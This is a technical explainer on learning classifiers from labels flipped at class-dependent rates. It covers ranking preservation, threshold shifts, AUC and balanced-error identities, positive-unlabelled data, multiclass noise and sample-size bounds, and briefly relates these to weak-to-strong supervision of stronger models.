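# Learning from labels flipped at class-dependent rates, and when a weak supervisor's errors behave that way

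## What is class-conditional label noise?

Class-conditional label noise is a model of errors in the labels used to train classifiers. It makes the simplifying assumption that the chance of a label being wrong depends only on the example's true class. A classifier learns from examples that each pair an input with a label, and in most real datasets some of the labels are wrong. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, trace such errors to labellers who lack the information they need, experts who make mistakes or disagree, and encoding faults.

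Take a model, the student, that learns to judge whether answers to questions are correct. Its training labels come from a supervisor who makes mistakes. Write X for everything the student sees (the text of the question and the answer), Y for the true label (positive if the answer is correct, negative if it is wrong) and Ỹ for the observed label, which is the verdict the supervisor recorded. This supervisor marks 30% of correct answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right. Those two numbers are the flip rates:

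ρ+ = P(Ỹ = −1 | Y = +1) = 0.3

ρ− = P(Ỹ = +1 | Y = −1) = 0.1

Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the supervisor mislabels 180 of the correct answers (30%) and 40 of the wrong ones (10%), making it 78% accurate. These flip rates give the chance that an answer of a given true class is mislabeled, which differs from the chance that a given label is wrong. The supervisor's "wrong" labels are much less reliable than its "right" labels. Of the 460 answers it marks right, 40 are wrong (about 9%), while of the 540 it marks wrong, 180 are correct (a third).

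The model also requires that ρ+ + ρ− be less than 1. With rates of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the supervisor would mark 30% of the answers as correct in both classes, and its labels would carry no information about Y. If the sum exceeds 1, the labels are informative again but reversed, so an answer marked correct is less likely to be correct than one marked incorrect.

### What the condition rules out

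Label noise is class-conditional if the noisy label Ỹ is independent of the input X given the true label Y, or P(Ỹ | X, Y) = P(Ỹ | Y). Once you know whether an answer is correct, reading it doesn't help you predict whether the supervisor judged it wrongly. The condition fails if the supervisor rejects long correct answers more often than short correct ones, or accepts persuasive wrong answers more often than clumsy ones. It also fails in the most natural case, where the supervisor makes more mistakes on hard questions.

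Measuring the two flip rates doesn't show whether the condition holds. Suppose half of the 600 correct answers are long, and the supervisor rejects 5% of the short ones and 55% of the long ones. That makes 15 + 165 = 180 flips, so ρ+ is still 0.3 on average, but the condition fails badly because the flip rate depends heavily on length.

Error rates can also vary with something the student can see when the noise is class-conditional. Suppose 500 of the answers show their working and 400 of those are correct, while only 200 of the 500 without working are correct. At the original flip rates, the supervisor mislabels 26% of the answers with working and 18% of those without. The whole difference comes from the mix of correct and wrong answers in each group, so any test for class-conditional noise has to compare flip rates within a class.

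| Noise | Flip probability depends on | Example | Frénay and Kabán's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | nothing | 20% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones | completely at random |
| Class-conditional | Y | 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones | at random |
| Input-dependent | X, and possibly Y | 5% of short correct answers and 55% of long ones | not at random |

Symmetric noise is class-conditional noise with equal rates. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives crowdsourced image labelling, where people systematically confuse similar classes, as a typical source of class-conditional noise. Its standard case of input-dependent noise is medical image diagnosis, where the quality of each image matters. Here the rates become functions, ρ+(x) and ρ−(x). The paper requires their sum to stay below 1 at every input, so that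 the label is informative everywhere and doesn't just agree with the truth on average.

The term "instance-dependent noise" has both a narrow and a broad sense. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) uses it only for flips that vary with the input but are equally likely for both classes at a given input. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses it for flips that may depend on both the input and the class. The broad sense is more useful for describing supervisors, since a supervisor who is too easily persuaded will make different mistakes on correct and wrong answers.

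### Scores, thresholds and ways of counting errors

A student of this kind usually computes a score for each input and accepts the answer if the score is above a threshold. Here are six answers, scored on an arbitrary scale. The column η(x) gives the true posterior, P(Y = +1 | X = x), which is the share of correct answers among all those that look the same to the student.

| Answer | η(x) | Student's score | Truth |
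|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 2.1 | correct |
| B | 0.90 | 0.3 | correct |
| C | 0.70 | 1.2 | wrong |
| D | 0.60 | 0.9 | correct |
| E | 0.40 | −0.5 | correct |
| F | 0.20 | −1.4 | wrong |

The true ranking, given by the posteriors, is A to F. The student's scores rank B too low, giving the order A, C, D, B, E, F. With a threshold of 0, the student accepts A, B, C and D and makes two mistakes, C and E. Perfect knowledge of η with a threshold of 1/2 would produce the same decisions, so a flawed ranking does not always change the decisions. If the student's threshold rises to 1, its ranking stays the same, but it accepts only A and C and makes four mistakes out of six.

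AUC, short for "area under the ROC curve", measures only the ranking. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) defines it as how often a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as one half. Four correct and two wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The student ranks A above both C and F, but B, D and E above F only, so its AUC is 5/8, or 0.625. The true ranking also places B above C, so its AUC is 6/8, or 0.75.

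Balanced error evaluates decisions by averaging the error rates on the two classes. At threshold 0, the student rejects one of four correct answers and accepts one of two wrong ones, so its balanced error is (25% + 50%)/2 = 37.5%, while its ordinary error is 33%. The gap between the two measures widens when one class is rare. Even in this example, a rule that accepts every answer has the same ordinary error as the student, but its balanced error is 50%, no better than random guessing.

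The two measures also have different optimal thresholds on η, which are 1/2 for ordinary error and the overall share of positives, P(Y = +1), for balanced error. The threshold for balanced error follows from the formula that Ushio and colleagues derive for the lowest achievable balanced error.

### Flipped labels and real uncertainty

The true ranking scored only 0.75 on the six answers, even with correct labels, because answer C looked better than D and E but was wrong. Over a whole population, no ordering that uses only X has a higher AUC than the true ranking, but the true ranking's AUC is still generally below 1 because X often does not determine Y. For example, an answer about an obscure battle may give a plausible date that the student cannot confirm from the text.

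Menon and colleagues use "label noise" only for the extra uncertainty that the labelling process adds, and keep it separate from the uncertainty already present in the true labels. Suppose 1,000 answers all look like C. Of these, 700 are correct, and the supervisor marks 490 of them correct. It also marks 30 of the 300 wrong answers correct. The observed label Ỹ is therefore positive for 520 answers, so the noisy posterior η̃(x), the probability that Ỹ is positive given the input, is 0.52, while the true posterior is 0.70. A flawless supervisor would raise the noisy posterior to 0.70, but the student still couldn't tell which 300 answers were wrong. The error that even the best possible classifier makes under clean labels is called the Bayes error.

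A noise-blind student minimises an ordinary loss on the observed labels as if they were correct, a procedure that *Label Noise* (2024) calls "noise ignorant". It therefore learns η̃, but its users want η. Under class-conditional noise, it still learns the true ranking given enough data and capacity, though its threshold may be wrong.

### From one flip rate to two

The formal study of this kind of noise goes back to Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). In their example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers by sight from travellers whose luggage has been thoroughly searched. The search occasionally misses contraband, or finds some that another person hid in an innocent traveller's bag. These errors occur independently, with the same probability for smugglers and non-smugglers, and that probability is below one half. Angluin and Laird proved that, given a finite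 set of candidate rules and a large enough sample, the rule that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels is very probably close to the true one. They also assumed that the visible attributes distinguish smugglers from non-smugglers exactly, so η(x) is always 0 or 1 and flipped labels are the only source of uncertainty.

They said the model suits a setting in which a reliable process selects the examples and a separate, noisy one classifies them. They also gave a small example in which input-dependent errors defeat the method of picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. There are two inputs, a and b, both truly positive. Input a appears 10% of the time and has its label flipped with probability 0.6, while b appears 90% of the time and has a flip probability of 0.48. Overall, 49.2% of labels are wrong, which is under half. The true rule disagrees with all of these, but the false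 rule "only b is positive" disagrees with just 47.2% of labels, so the method picks the false rule. This happens only because the label at a is wrong more often than right.

Models with separate rates for the two classes appeared about a decade later. In *PAC Learning with Constant-Partition Classification Noise and Applications to Decision Tree Induction* (1997), Decatur let different groups of examples have different flip rates, and gave unequal rates of false positives and false negatives as one case. Menon and colleagues credit the class-conditional model itself to Blum and Mitchell (1998).

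Later work mostly builds on the version with ρ+ and ρ− from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013). They proved guarantees for training with general convex losses, the kind of penalty that practical classifiers minimise, and made no assumptions about the true distribution. η(x) could now take any value between 0 and 1, so one model included both real uncertainty about the true label and label flips. The theory assumed the flip rates were known, but in their experiments Natarajan and colleagues tuned them by cross-validation.

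One of their motivating cases shows why a single noise rate was too restrictive. Sometimes a dataset contains confirmed positives and many unlabelled examples, and the learner treats every unlabelled example as negative. In the running example, this would happen if somebody verified some of the correct answers and never looked at the rest. Then ρ− is zero, since no wrong answer gets a positive label, while ρ+ may be large. The noise is class-conditional if the checker chose at random which correct answers to verify, but not if they tended to check the short ones first.

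### Weak supervisors and strong students

In all of this work the labeller is just a source of errors, and nobody asks whether it is more or less capable than the learner. That comparison is central to Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI. Their concern is that people will one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably evaluate, and they study a stand-in for that situation with a small language model as the supervisor. They train the small model on true labels and have it label fresh examples, then train a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also train the larger model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, locates the weakly supervised student between the other two:

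PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor in the running example is 78% accurate. If the ceiling is 94% and the student reaches 90%, PGR is 12/16, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes. When performance is measured by accuracy, as here, PGR depends on the student's threshold as well as on how well it ranks examples.

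The theory of label noise offers a possible explanation for how a student can outperform its teacher. If a supervisor's errors were class-conditional, a strong student with enough data would recover the true ranking from the bad labels, however weak the supervisor, as long as the flip rates for the two classes, ρ+ and ρ−, summed to less than 1. But Burns and colleagues describe their weak models' errors as "instance-dependent" and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. This is to be expected, because a weak model labels an answer using the same text the student reads, so the student can learn the features that mislead the weak model. Are a supervisor's errors ever class-conditional, and if they are only approximately so, how much of the guarantee still holds?

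## Why does the true ranking survive, and when does the decision threshold move?

Class-conditional flips compress all the probabilities that a student learns by the same increasing linear function, so inputs with higher true probabilities also have higher noisy ones, and the ranking survives. But for most pairs of flip rates, the original cut-off between accepting and rejecting is wrong for the noisy probabilities.

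### From the true posterior to the noisy one

Take an input x and ask how likely its label is to be positive. Either the answer is correct and kept its label, or the answer is wrong and its label flipped:

η̃(x) = P(Ỹ = +1 | Y = +1, X = x) · η(x) + P(Ỹ = +1 | Y = −1, X = x) · (1 − η(x))

This is the law of total probability, and it holds for any labeller. The next line needs the independence condition, because X = x drops out of both label probabilities and leaves two constants:

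η̃(x) = (1 − ρ+) · η(x) + ρ− · (1 − η(x))

Collecting the terms in η(x) gives

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) · η(x) + ρ−

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this identity for class-conditional noise, along with a more general relation for a wider family of label corruptions. With the running example's flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the identity becomes η̃ = 0.6η + 0.1. The slope is positive whenever ρ+ + ρ− is below 1, so sorting inputs by η̃ gives the same order as sorting them by η. If the flip rates varied with x, the slope and intercept would vary too, and two inputs could swap places in the ranking.

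A noise-blind student never sees η̃, only labels, but its loss function pulls it towards η̃ anyway. Suppose it reports a probability q for all the answers that look like C, 52% of which carry positive labels. Under log loss it pays −ln q for each positive label and −ln(1 − q) for each negative one, so its average loss is

−0.52 ln q − 0.48 ln(1 − q)

The derivative is zero only at q = 0.52. Reporting the true posterior of 0.70 would give the student an expected loss of 0.763 per answer, against 0.692 for reporting 0.52, so training pushes the student away from the true posterior. Squared loss is also minimised at 0.52, since the derivative of 0.52(1 − q)² + 0.48q² is 2(q − 0.52). A loss is strictly proper if the real probability of the label is the only report that minimises its expected value.

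This argument treats every input separately, so it assumes a student flexible enough to set q at one input without changing it at another (a more limited model can get even the ranking wrong). It also assumes enough data for the flips to average out. The result depends on the loss as well. The hinge loss used in support vector machines has its minimum at the sign of η̃ − 1/2, so a student trained on it learns which side of 1/2 each input falls on, but not the order of inputs on the same side.

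### The boundary usually moves

The student's decisions can change even when its ranking survives. Here are the six answers from before, with the noisy posterior that a noise-blind student would learn for each and the decision it would make at a threshold of 1/2.

| Answer | η(x) | η̃(x) | Decision from η | Noise-blind decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.67 | accept | accept |
| B | 0.90 | 0.64 | accept | accept |
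| C | 0.70 | 0.52 | accept | accept |
| D | 0.60 | 0.46 | accept | reject |
| E | 0.40 | 0.34 | reject | reject |
| F | 0.20 | 0.22 | reject | reject |

The order is intact, but D has changed sides. Solving 0.6η + 0.1 = 0.5 gives η = 0.667, so the student now demands a two-thirds chance of being correct before it accepts an answer. Natarajan and colleagues give the general form of this shifted cut on η:

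(1/2 − ρ−) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

The threshold that minimizes ordinary error is still η = 1/2, which corresponds to a noisy posterior of (1 − ρ+ + ρ−)/2, or 0.4 here. Among 1,000 answers that look like D, 600 are correct. The student that ignores the noise rejects them all and makes 600 mistakes, while a student with the right threshold accepts them all and makes 400.

Testing on held-out labels from the same supervisor won't expose the problem, because 54% of the labels on answers like D are negative, and rejecting those answers therefore looks more accurate than accepting them.

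When ρ+ is the larger rate, as here, the student becomes too strict, and when ρ− is larger it becomes too lenient. If the supervisor rejected 60% of correct answers and still accepted 10% of wrong ones, the line would be η̃ = 0.3η + 0.1, which never rises above 0.4, so the student would reject every answer despite ranking them perfectly. With 600 correct answers in 1,000, the supervisor would be 60% accurate and the student 40%, so accuracy alone would not show that the student had learned the ranking. Against the earlier ceiling of 94%, the performance gap recovered would be −0.59.

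Under symmetric noise, where both classes flip at the same rate ρ, the boundary does not move. The identity becomes η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(η − 1/2), so both sides change sign at the same point.

The decisions also stay the same if X determines Y and each flip rate is below one half. Then η(x) is always 0 or 1, and the noisy posterior takes only two values, 0.1 and 0.7 at the running rates, with the usual cut of 1/2 between them. A noise-blind student with unlimited data would get every answer right even though 22% of its labels are wrong, which is the clearest case of a student outperforming its teacher. More generally, the decisions stay the same if no input has a true posterior between 1/2 and the shifted cut. Angluin and Laird's original setting had equal flip rates and a deterministic truth, which may be why the stronger claim sounds familiar.

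Someone who knows the flip rates can easily move the threshold to 0.4, or reweight the loss during training to get the same effect. Without the rates, there may be no way to find the right threshold. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that in most classification problems with noisy labels, the data do not determine the best decision rule, however many examples there are.

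The six answers show why. Suppose the flip rates were 0.2 and 0.2 instead of 0.3 and 0.1, so that η̃ = 0.6η + 0.2. The noisy posteriors in the table would then correspond to true posteriors of about 0.78, 0.73, 0.53, 0.43, 0.23 and 0.03. The labels and the ranking would be the same under either pair of rates, but a student should accept D under the original rates, where η is 0.60, and reject it under the new ones, where η is 0.43.

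Knowing the true share of correct answers would rule out at least one of the two worlds, because the six true posteriors average 0.625 in the first and 0.458 in the second. The same paper gives a weighted-loss algorithm that provably learns the best rule without knowing the flip rates when there are two equally common classes. Inputs whose true class is certain would also help, because the flip rates can be measured directly from their labels.

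### Balanced error and AUC

The exception for equally common classes comes from a property of balanced error, which is lowest when η is cut at π = P(Y = +1), the share of inputs that are truly positive. Averaging both sides of the identity over all inputs gives the share of positive labels, π̃ = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)π + ρ−, so the same line maps η to η̃ and π to π̃. Cutting the noisy posterior at π̃ is therefore the same as cutting the true posterior at π. In the running example, π is 0.6 and π̃ is 0.46, because the supervisor marked 460 of 1,000 answers right. The student can find π̃ by counting labels. If the classes are equally common, π is 1/2, and the same cut also minimises ordinary error.

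Menon and colleagues express the effect of label flips on balanced error and AUC using two contamination rates, which are easy to confuse with the flip rates. Their α is the share of cases labelled positive that are truly negative, and β is the share of cases labelled negative that are truly positive.

With 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, the supervisor in the running example marks 350 + 50 = 400 answers right and 150 + 450 = 600 wrong. So α = 50/400 = 0.125 and β = 150/600 = 0.25, while the flip rates remain ρ− = 0.1 and ρ+ = 0.3. Writing BER for balanced error, the identities are:

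BER on noisy labels = (1 − α − β) · BER on true labels + (α + β)/2

AUC on noisy labels = (1 − α − β) · AUC on true labels + (α + β)/2

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*, prove the AUC identity by sorting the pairs that go into the measure. Each pair matches a case labelled positive with a case labelled negative, and either label may be wrong. For a student whose AUC on true labels is 0.90, the pairs divide like this:

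| Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Share of pairs | Labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | 65.6% | 90% |
| correct | correct | 21.9% | 50% |
| wrong | wrong | 9.4% | 50% |
| wrong | correct | 3.1% | 10% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives 0.75, so a clean AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.75 on noisy labels. The 50% entries assume that flips depend only on the true class. Two correct answers with different noisy labels are then two randomly chosen correct answers, and neither is more likely to have the higher score. The assumption would fail if the supervisor tended to reject long correct answers.

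Even a perfect ranking would score only 0.81 on these labels, and a student that scores 0.80 on the true labels would score 0.69. The differences between students shrink, but the better student still scores higher.

The shrinkage depends on how common each class is, even with fixed flip rates. If only 1% of answers were correct, most of the positive labels would be mistakes, α would rise to 0.93, and a clean AUC of 0.90 would fall to 0.525 on the noisy labels. The true ranking would still score best on them, but it would take a lot of data to detect this.

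Menon and colleagues also show that balanced error is essentially the only measure a student can optimise in this way without knowing the noise rates. Their argument for class-conditional noise starts with a measure whose best threshold on η is t(π), which may depend on the share of positives π but not on the noise. On noisy labels the threshold becomes (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)t(π) + ρ−, and a student who doesn't know the rates has to work it out from π̃ alone.

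In a population with no positives, π̃ equals ρ− whatever ρ+ is, so the cut cannot depend on ρ+ either. Therefore t(0) must be 0, and the noisy cut must be ρ−, which equals π̃. Since ρ− could be any rate, the only possible rule is to cut at π̃, and that rule is right only for a measure whose clean cut is π.

Class-dependent label flips don't change which ranking has the best AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a decision threshold. AUC is also a rescaled average of balanced error over many thresholds, and the flips don't change which classifier has the lowest balanced error. If both classes' labels flip at the same rate, the best classifier under ordinary error stays the same too, because its threshold stays at 1/2.

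Balanced error is still not a substitute for accuracy. If 90% of answers were correct, setting the threshold at the share of positive labels would minimise balanced error, but it would reject every answer with a true posterior below 0.9, including many correct ones.

Menon and colleagues tested the theory by flipping labels in standard datasets, training a small neural network on the noisy labels and scoring it on clean ones. On images of the digits 3 and 8, with ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.4, AUC fell from 99.1% to 98.8% and balanced error rose from 3.6% to 4.1%. On Spambase, a smaller dataset, AUC fell from 97.5% to 95.1% and balanced error rose from 6.9% to 10.5%. Independence held by construction in all these experiments, so they test how well the theory holds with limited data but provide no evidence about real labellers.

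On a third dataset, Segment, AUC stayed above 99.9% at the same flip rates, but balanced error rose from zero to 3.2%, probably because of where the cut fell. The classes are almost perfectly separable, so the noisy posterior is near 0.4 for true negatives and near 0.8 for true positives. Only one case in seven is positive, so π̃, the share of positive labels, is about 0.46. That is close enough to the negatives for small estimation errors to push some of them above the cut. With a cut based on estimated flip rates, which should fall near 0.6, ordinary error was only 0.3%. Cutting at π̃ is right in the limit but can be fragile in finite samples.

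### Positive and unlabelled cases

When a checker confirms some of the correct answers and no incorrect ones, and the learner treats every unconfirmed answer as negative, ρ− is zero. The identity's intercept is then zero too, which leaves η̃(x) = (1 − ρ+)η(x). The noisy posterior is the true posterior multiplied by the share of correct answers that the checker confirmed.

Suppose the checker confirms a random 30% of the 600 correct answers. The data then contain 180 positives and 820 unlabelled answers, 420 of which are correct. No noisy posterior exceeds 0.3, so a student that ignores the noise and uses a threshold of 1/2 accepts nothing. The right threshold for ordinary error is 0.15, half the confirmation rate, so setting it requires knowing that rate. The right threshold for balanced error is 0.18, the share of all answers that were confirmed, which can be computed from the data alone.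 The ranking needs no correction, but a student with a true AUC of 0.90 would score only 0.695 on these labels, because more than half of the "negatives" are correct answers.

Menon and colleagues credit Lee and Liu (2003) with showing that a learner here can also compare classifiers by the product of precision and recall, up to a constant factor, without knowing the confirmation rate. Recall is the share of correct answers that a classifier accepts, and the learner can estimate it from the confirmed answers because they are a random sample of the correct ones. The only other quantity needed is the share of all answers the classifier accepts, which the learner can measure without labels.

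In a second version of the problem, researchers collect the confirmed positives separately from the unlabelled pool, as when a hospital adds records of known patients to a sample of the general population. The ratio of positives to unlabelled cases then depends on how many of each the researchers collected, and the noise is no longer class-conditional in general. Menon and colleagues also cover this case, by describing each labelled set as a mixture of the two true classes. η̃ is no longer a straight-line function of η, but it still rises everywhere with η, so the ranking survives. Here α is 0 and β is π, so the identity gives a student with a true AUC of 0.90 a measured AUC of 0.66 if 60% of the pool is positive.

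### Training objectives that target the ranking

Search engines learn to order documents from clicks, which are a noisy sign of relevance. Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, asks when noisy labels lead to the same choice of ranking model as clean ones. He calls a loss order-preserving if, for any two models, the difference between their expected losses on noisy labels is a fixed positive multiple of the difference on clean labels. AUC has this property, and so does discounted cumulative gain, a standard search measure that adds up the relevant documents in a list and gives more weight to those near the top. This is again because a document's expected noisy label is a linear function of its true label, which makes the whole sum linear too.

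Haddad also proves that log loss is not order-preserving. This is consistent with log loss leading a student to the true ranking, because that claim is about the student that reaches the minimum loss. Suppose X determines Y, 10% of labels flip in each class, and a student gives every correct answer a score of +10 and every wrong one −10. Its ranking is perfect, but its confidence on the flipped labels raises its average log loss to 1.00. A student that gives everything a score of 0 has no ranking but a lower loss, 0.69. Scores of ±2.2 keep the perfect ranking and bring the loss down to 0.33, the lowest possible value. Log loss on noisy labels is therefore a poor way to choose between students that have not reached the minimum, and AUC on the same labels is safer.

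A simple way to make a loss order-preserving is to make it symmetric, so that the losses for a score and its negative always add up to the same constant. Haddad trained linear models on four datasets with symmetric and ordinary losses. A symmetric version of RankNet, a loss that compares documents in pairs, tended to do best at high noise levels. The symmetric version of log loss did badly on two datasets at every noise level, perhaps because it is harder to optimise. The ordinary losses were competitive when there was little noise.

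Haddad's derivations assume equal flip rates. A footnote claims that unequal rates change almost nothing, which is true of AUC and discounted cumulative gain but false of ordinary error, as the threshold shift shows. Haddad also counts the hinge loss as symmetric, but its values for the two labels add up to a constant only for scores between −1 and 1. The sum is 2 at a score of 0.5 and 3 at a score of 2.

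The same idea also applies to training language models on human preferences, where a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, training improves on the starting model if the learned reward ranks responses as the true reward does, even if its scale is badly distorted. The assumptions include that people prefer the truly better response more often than not and that there is room for improvement.

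### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, a matrix replaces the two flip rates. Write T(j, k) for the probability that a case of true class j receives label k. The step that gave the straight line for two classes now gives one equation per class, as in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) and *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020):

η̃k(x) = Σj T(j, k) · ηj(x)

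It is natural to hope that the most probable class survives if each class usually keeps its own label, which is to say if the diagonal of T dominates. It need not. Imagine a supervisor who grades answers as correct, partly correct or wrong, and who retreats to the middle grade when unsure:

| True class | Labelled correct | Labelled partly correct | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
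| partly correct | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| wrong | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Every class keeps its label at least 60% of the time. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, a 20% chance of being partly correct and a 30% chance of being wrong. Its label will be "correct" 31% of the time, "partly correct" 50% of the time and "wrong" 19% of the time. The least likely true class is the most likely label, so a noise-blind student with unlimited data will predict "partly correct".

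*Label Noise* measures this with relative signal strength. Roughly, this divides each rival class's gap behind the leading class under noisy labels by the same gap under clean labels, and takes the smallest ratio. It is zero for the answer above, as it is wherever the most probable class changes. For answer C in the two-class example, the student's decision is still right, but the margin falls from 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 under clean labels to 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 under noisy labels, so the signal strength is 0.1.

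With three classes, label noise can also change the ranking. Suppose one answer has probability 0.50 of being correct and is otherwise wrong, while another has probability 0.49 of being correct and 0.30 of being partly correct, and is otherwise wrong. The first is more likely to be correct, but its chance of being labeled "correct" is 0.300, against 0.309 for the second. This cannot happen with two classes, because η alone determines the whole distribution. With three, the ranking of inputs by the probability of class k is preserved if every other class is mislabeled as k at the same rate, because the chance of the label k is then a linear function of the probability of class k, as it is with two classes. If labels flip at the same rate in every class and the errors spread evenly over the other classes, the same line applies to every class. The most probable class is then also the most probable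 label, as long as the error rate for three classes is below two thirds.

### What happens to the probabilities

Even when the ranking and the decisions both survive, the student's probabilities are wrong. At the running example's flip rates, they range from 0.1 for a certainly wrong answer to 0.7 for a certainly correct one. They are too low for answers with a true posterior above 0.25 and too high for answers below it. A student set to respond only when its probability is at least 0.9 would never respond.

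The student would pass a calibration check against the supervisor's labels, because it has learned to predict those labels accurately. Of the answers it rates at 0.52, 52% have positive labels.

If the flip rates are known, inverting the line recovers the true posterior: η = (η̃ − ρ−)/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−). Dividing by 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, here 0.6, magnifies any error in the student's estimate of η̃. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives a correction of this kind for use at test time on the output of a network already trained on noisy labels.

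If the flip rates are unknown, a set of clean labels can replace them. Haddad suggests training the ranking on plentiful noisy data and using a small clean sample to choose the threshold. To recover whole probabilities, Ushio and colleagues use isotonic regression, which sorts cases by their distorted probability and fits the non-decreasing curve closest to the clean labels. In their simulations, this produced estimates of the best achievable balanced error and AUC that were close to the true values, while estimates from the raw distorted probabilities were far off. The method works without the flip rates or a formula for the distortion, but the distortion must preserve the order of the cases, because a non-decreasing curve cannot correct the order of cases that the noise has swapped.

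## How many noisy examples does a learner need?

The student recovers the true ranking only if it has enough data for the flips to average out. With symmetric noise at flip rate ν, the number of examples it needs grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ν)². It therefore needs about 16 times as many examples from a supervisor who is wrong 40% of the time as from one who is wrong 10% of the time.

### The rule that disagrees least

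Angluin and Laird derived a bound for a student choosing from a list of N candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. Take a rule that gives the wrong verdict on a share e of inputs. It disagrees with the recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label has flipped:

e(1 − ν) + (1 − e)ν = ν + (1 − 2ν)e

The correct rule disagrees with the noisy labels at rate ν, and every rule with some error disagrees more often. At ν = 0.3, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a rule with a true error of 5% disagrees with 32%. On clean labels they would disagree with 0% and 5%, so the noise shrinks the gap between them from five percentage points to two.

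In a small sample, chance can easily wipe out a lead of two points. Let ε be the largest error the student will tolerate and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The correct rule leads any rule with error above ε by at least s = ε(1 − 2ν). For a bad rule to win, either the correct rule's observed disagreement must rise by at least s/2 or the bad rule's must fall by at least s/2. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a sample average strays far from its expected value. With m examples, it gives each of these two events a probability of at most exp(−ms²/2).

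There are at most N accidents to guard against, one for each rule. Angluin and Laird allow each a probability of δ/2N (δ/N would do), which gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ν)²)

With a million candidate rules and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 87,500 examples at ν = 0.3 and 350,000 at ν = 0.4. The number of candidates matters much less because the sample size grows only with its logarithm. A thousand times as many rules would add only 40% to the sample.

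The bound is loose, though. At ν = 0 it gives 14,000 examples, but (1/ε) ln(N/δ), or about 340, are enough when the labels are clean, because the student can discard any rule that makes a single mistake. Angluin and Laird mention a better bound by Laird that depends on 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The improvement is possible because only the examples on which two rules differ can separate them. A rule with error e differs from the correct one on about em of the m examples. It fits the labels at least as well as the correct rule only if at least half of those em labels have flipped, which happens with probability roughly exp(−em(1 − 2ν)²/2) or less. This gives a requirement of 2 ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2ν)²) examples.

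| Flip rate ν | Lead over a rule with 5% error | Examples, 1/ε² bound | Examples, 1/ε bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 14,000 | 670 |
| 0.1 | 4 points | 21,900 | 1,050 |
| 0.3 | 2 points | 87,500 | 4,200 |
| 0.4 | 1 point | 350,000 | 16,800 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 points | 1,400,000 | 67,200 |

The noise factor is the same in both columns, and a tighter analysis won't remove it. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the 1/ε bound to infinite families of rules by replacing ln N with the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. It also proves that the resulting sample size cannot be significantly reduced.

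Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, get lower bounds by comparing the information a learner needs with the information its sample contains. A yes-or-no label carries at most 0.119 bits about the truth at ν = 0.3 and 0.029 bits at ν = 0.4, a ratio of about four, which matches the table. By their formula, picking out one of a million clearly different rules with 95% confidence takes about 18 bits. Any method therefore needs at least about 150 labels at ν = 0.3 or 620 at ν = 0.4, and a real learner may need far more. Gentile and Helmbold also show that for some natural families a constant level of noise adds a factor of log(1/ε), so high accuracy takes even more labels.

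### Estimating the noise rate

The student can find the least-disagreeing rule without knowing ν, but it needs an upper bound on ν to know how many examples to collect. The correct rule disagrees with a share ν of the labels on average, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of ν. Angluin and Laird start with a guess that ν is below 1/4, then try 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to 1/2 and drawing a larger sample each time. The procedure stops when the lowest observed rate is clearly below the current guess.

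If ν is 0.3, the procedure will very probably stop by the third round, with an upper bound of 3/8 or 7/16. Overestimating ν increases the number of examples required. Using 7/16 instead of 0.3 in the 1/ε² formula raises it from 87,500 to about 900,000.

The estimate requires one of the candidate rules to make no mistakes on clean labels. Otherwise, even the best rule's disagreement rate mixes its own mistakes with the flips. This is why the flip rates could not be recovered from the noisy posteriors of the six answers, several of which were truly uncertain.

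### When the search takes too long

Having enough data doesn't guarantee that the student can find the best rule in a reasonable time. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is intractable in general, even for rules of the form "accept if all of these features are present". Deciding whether any such rule disagrees with at most c labels is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

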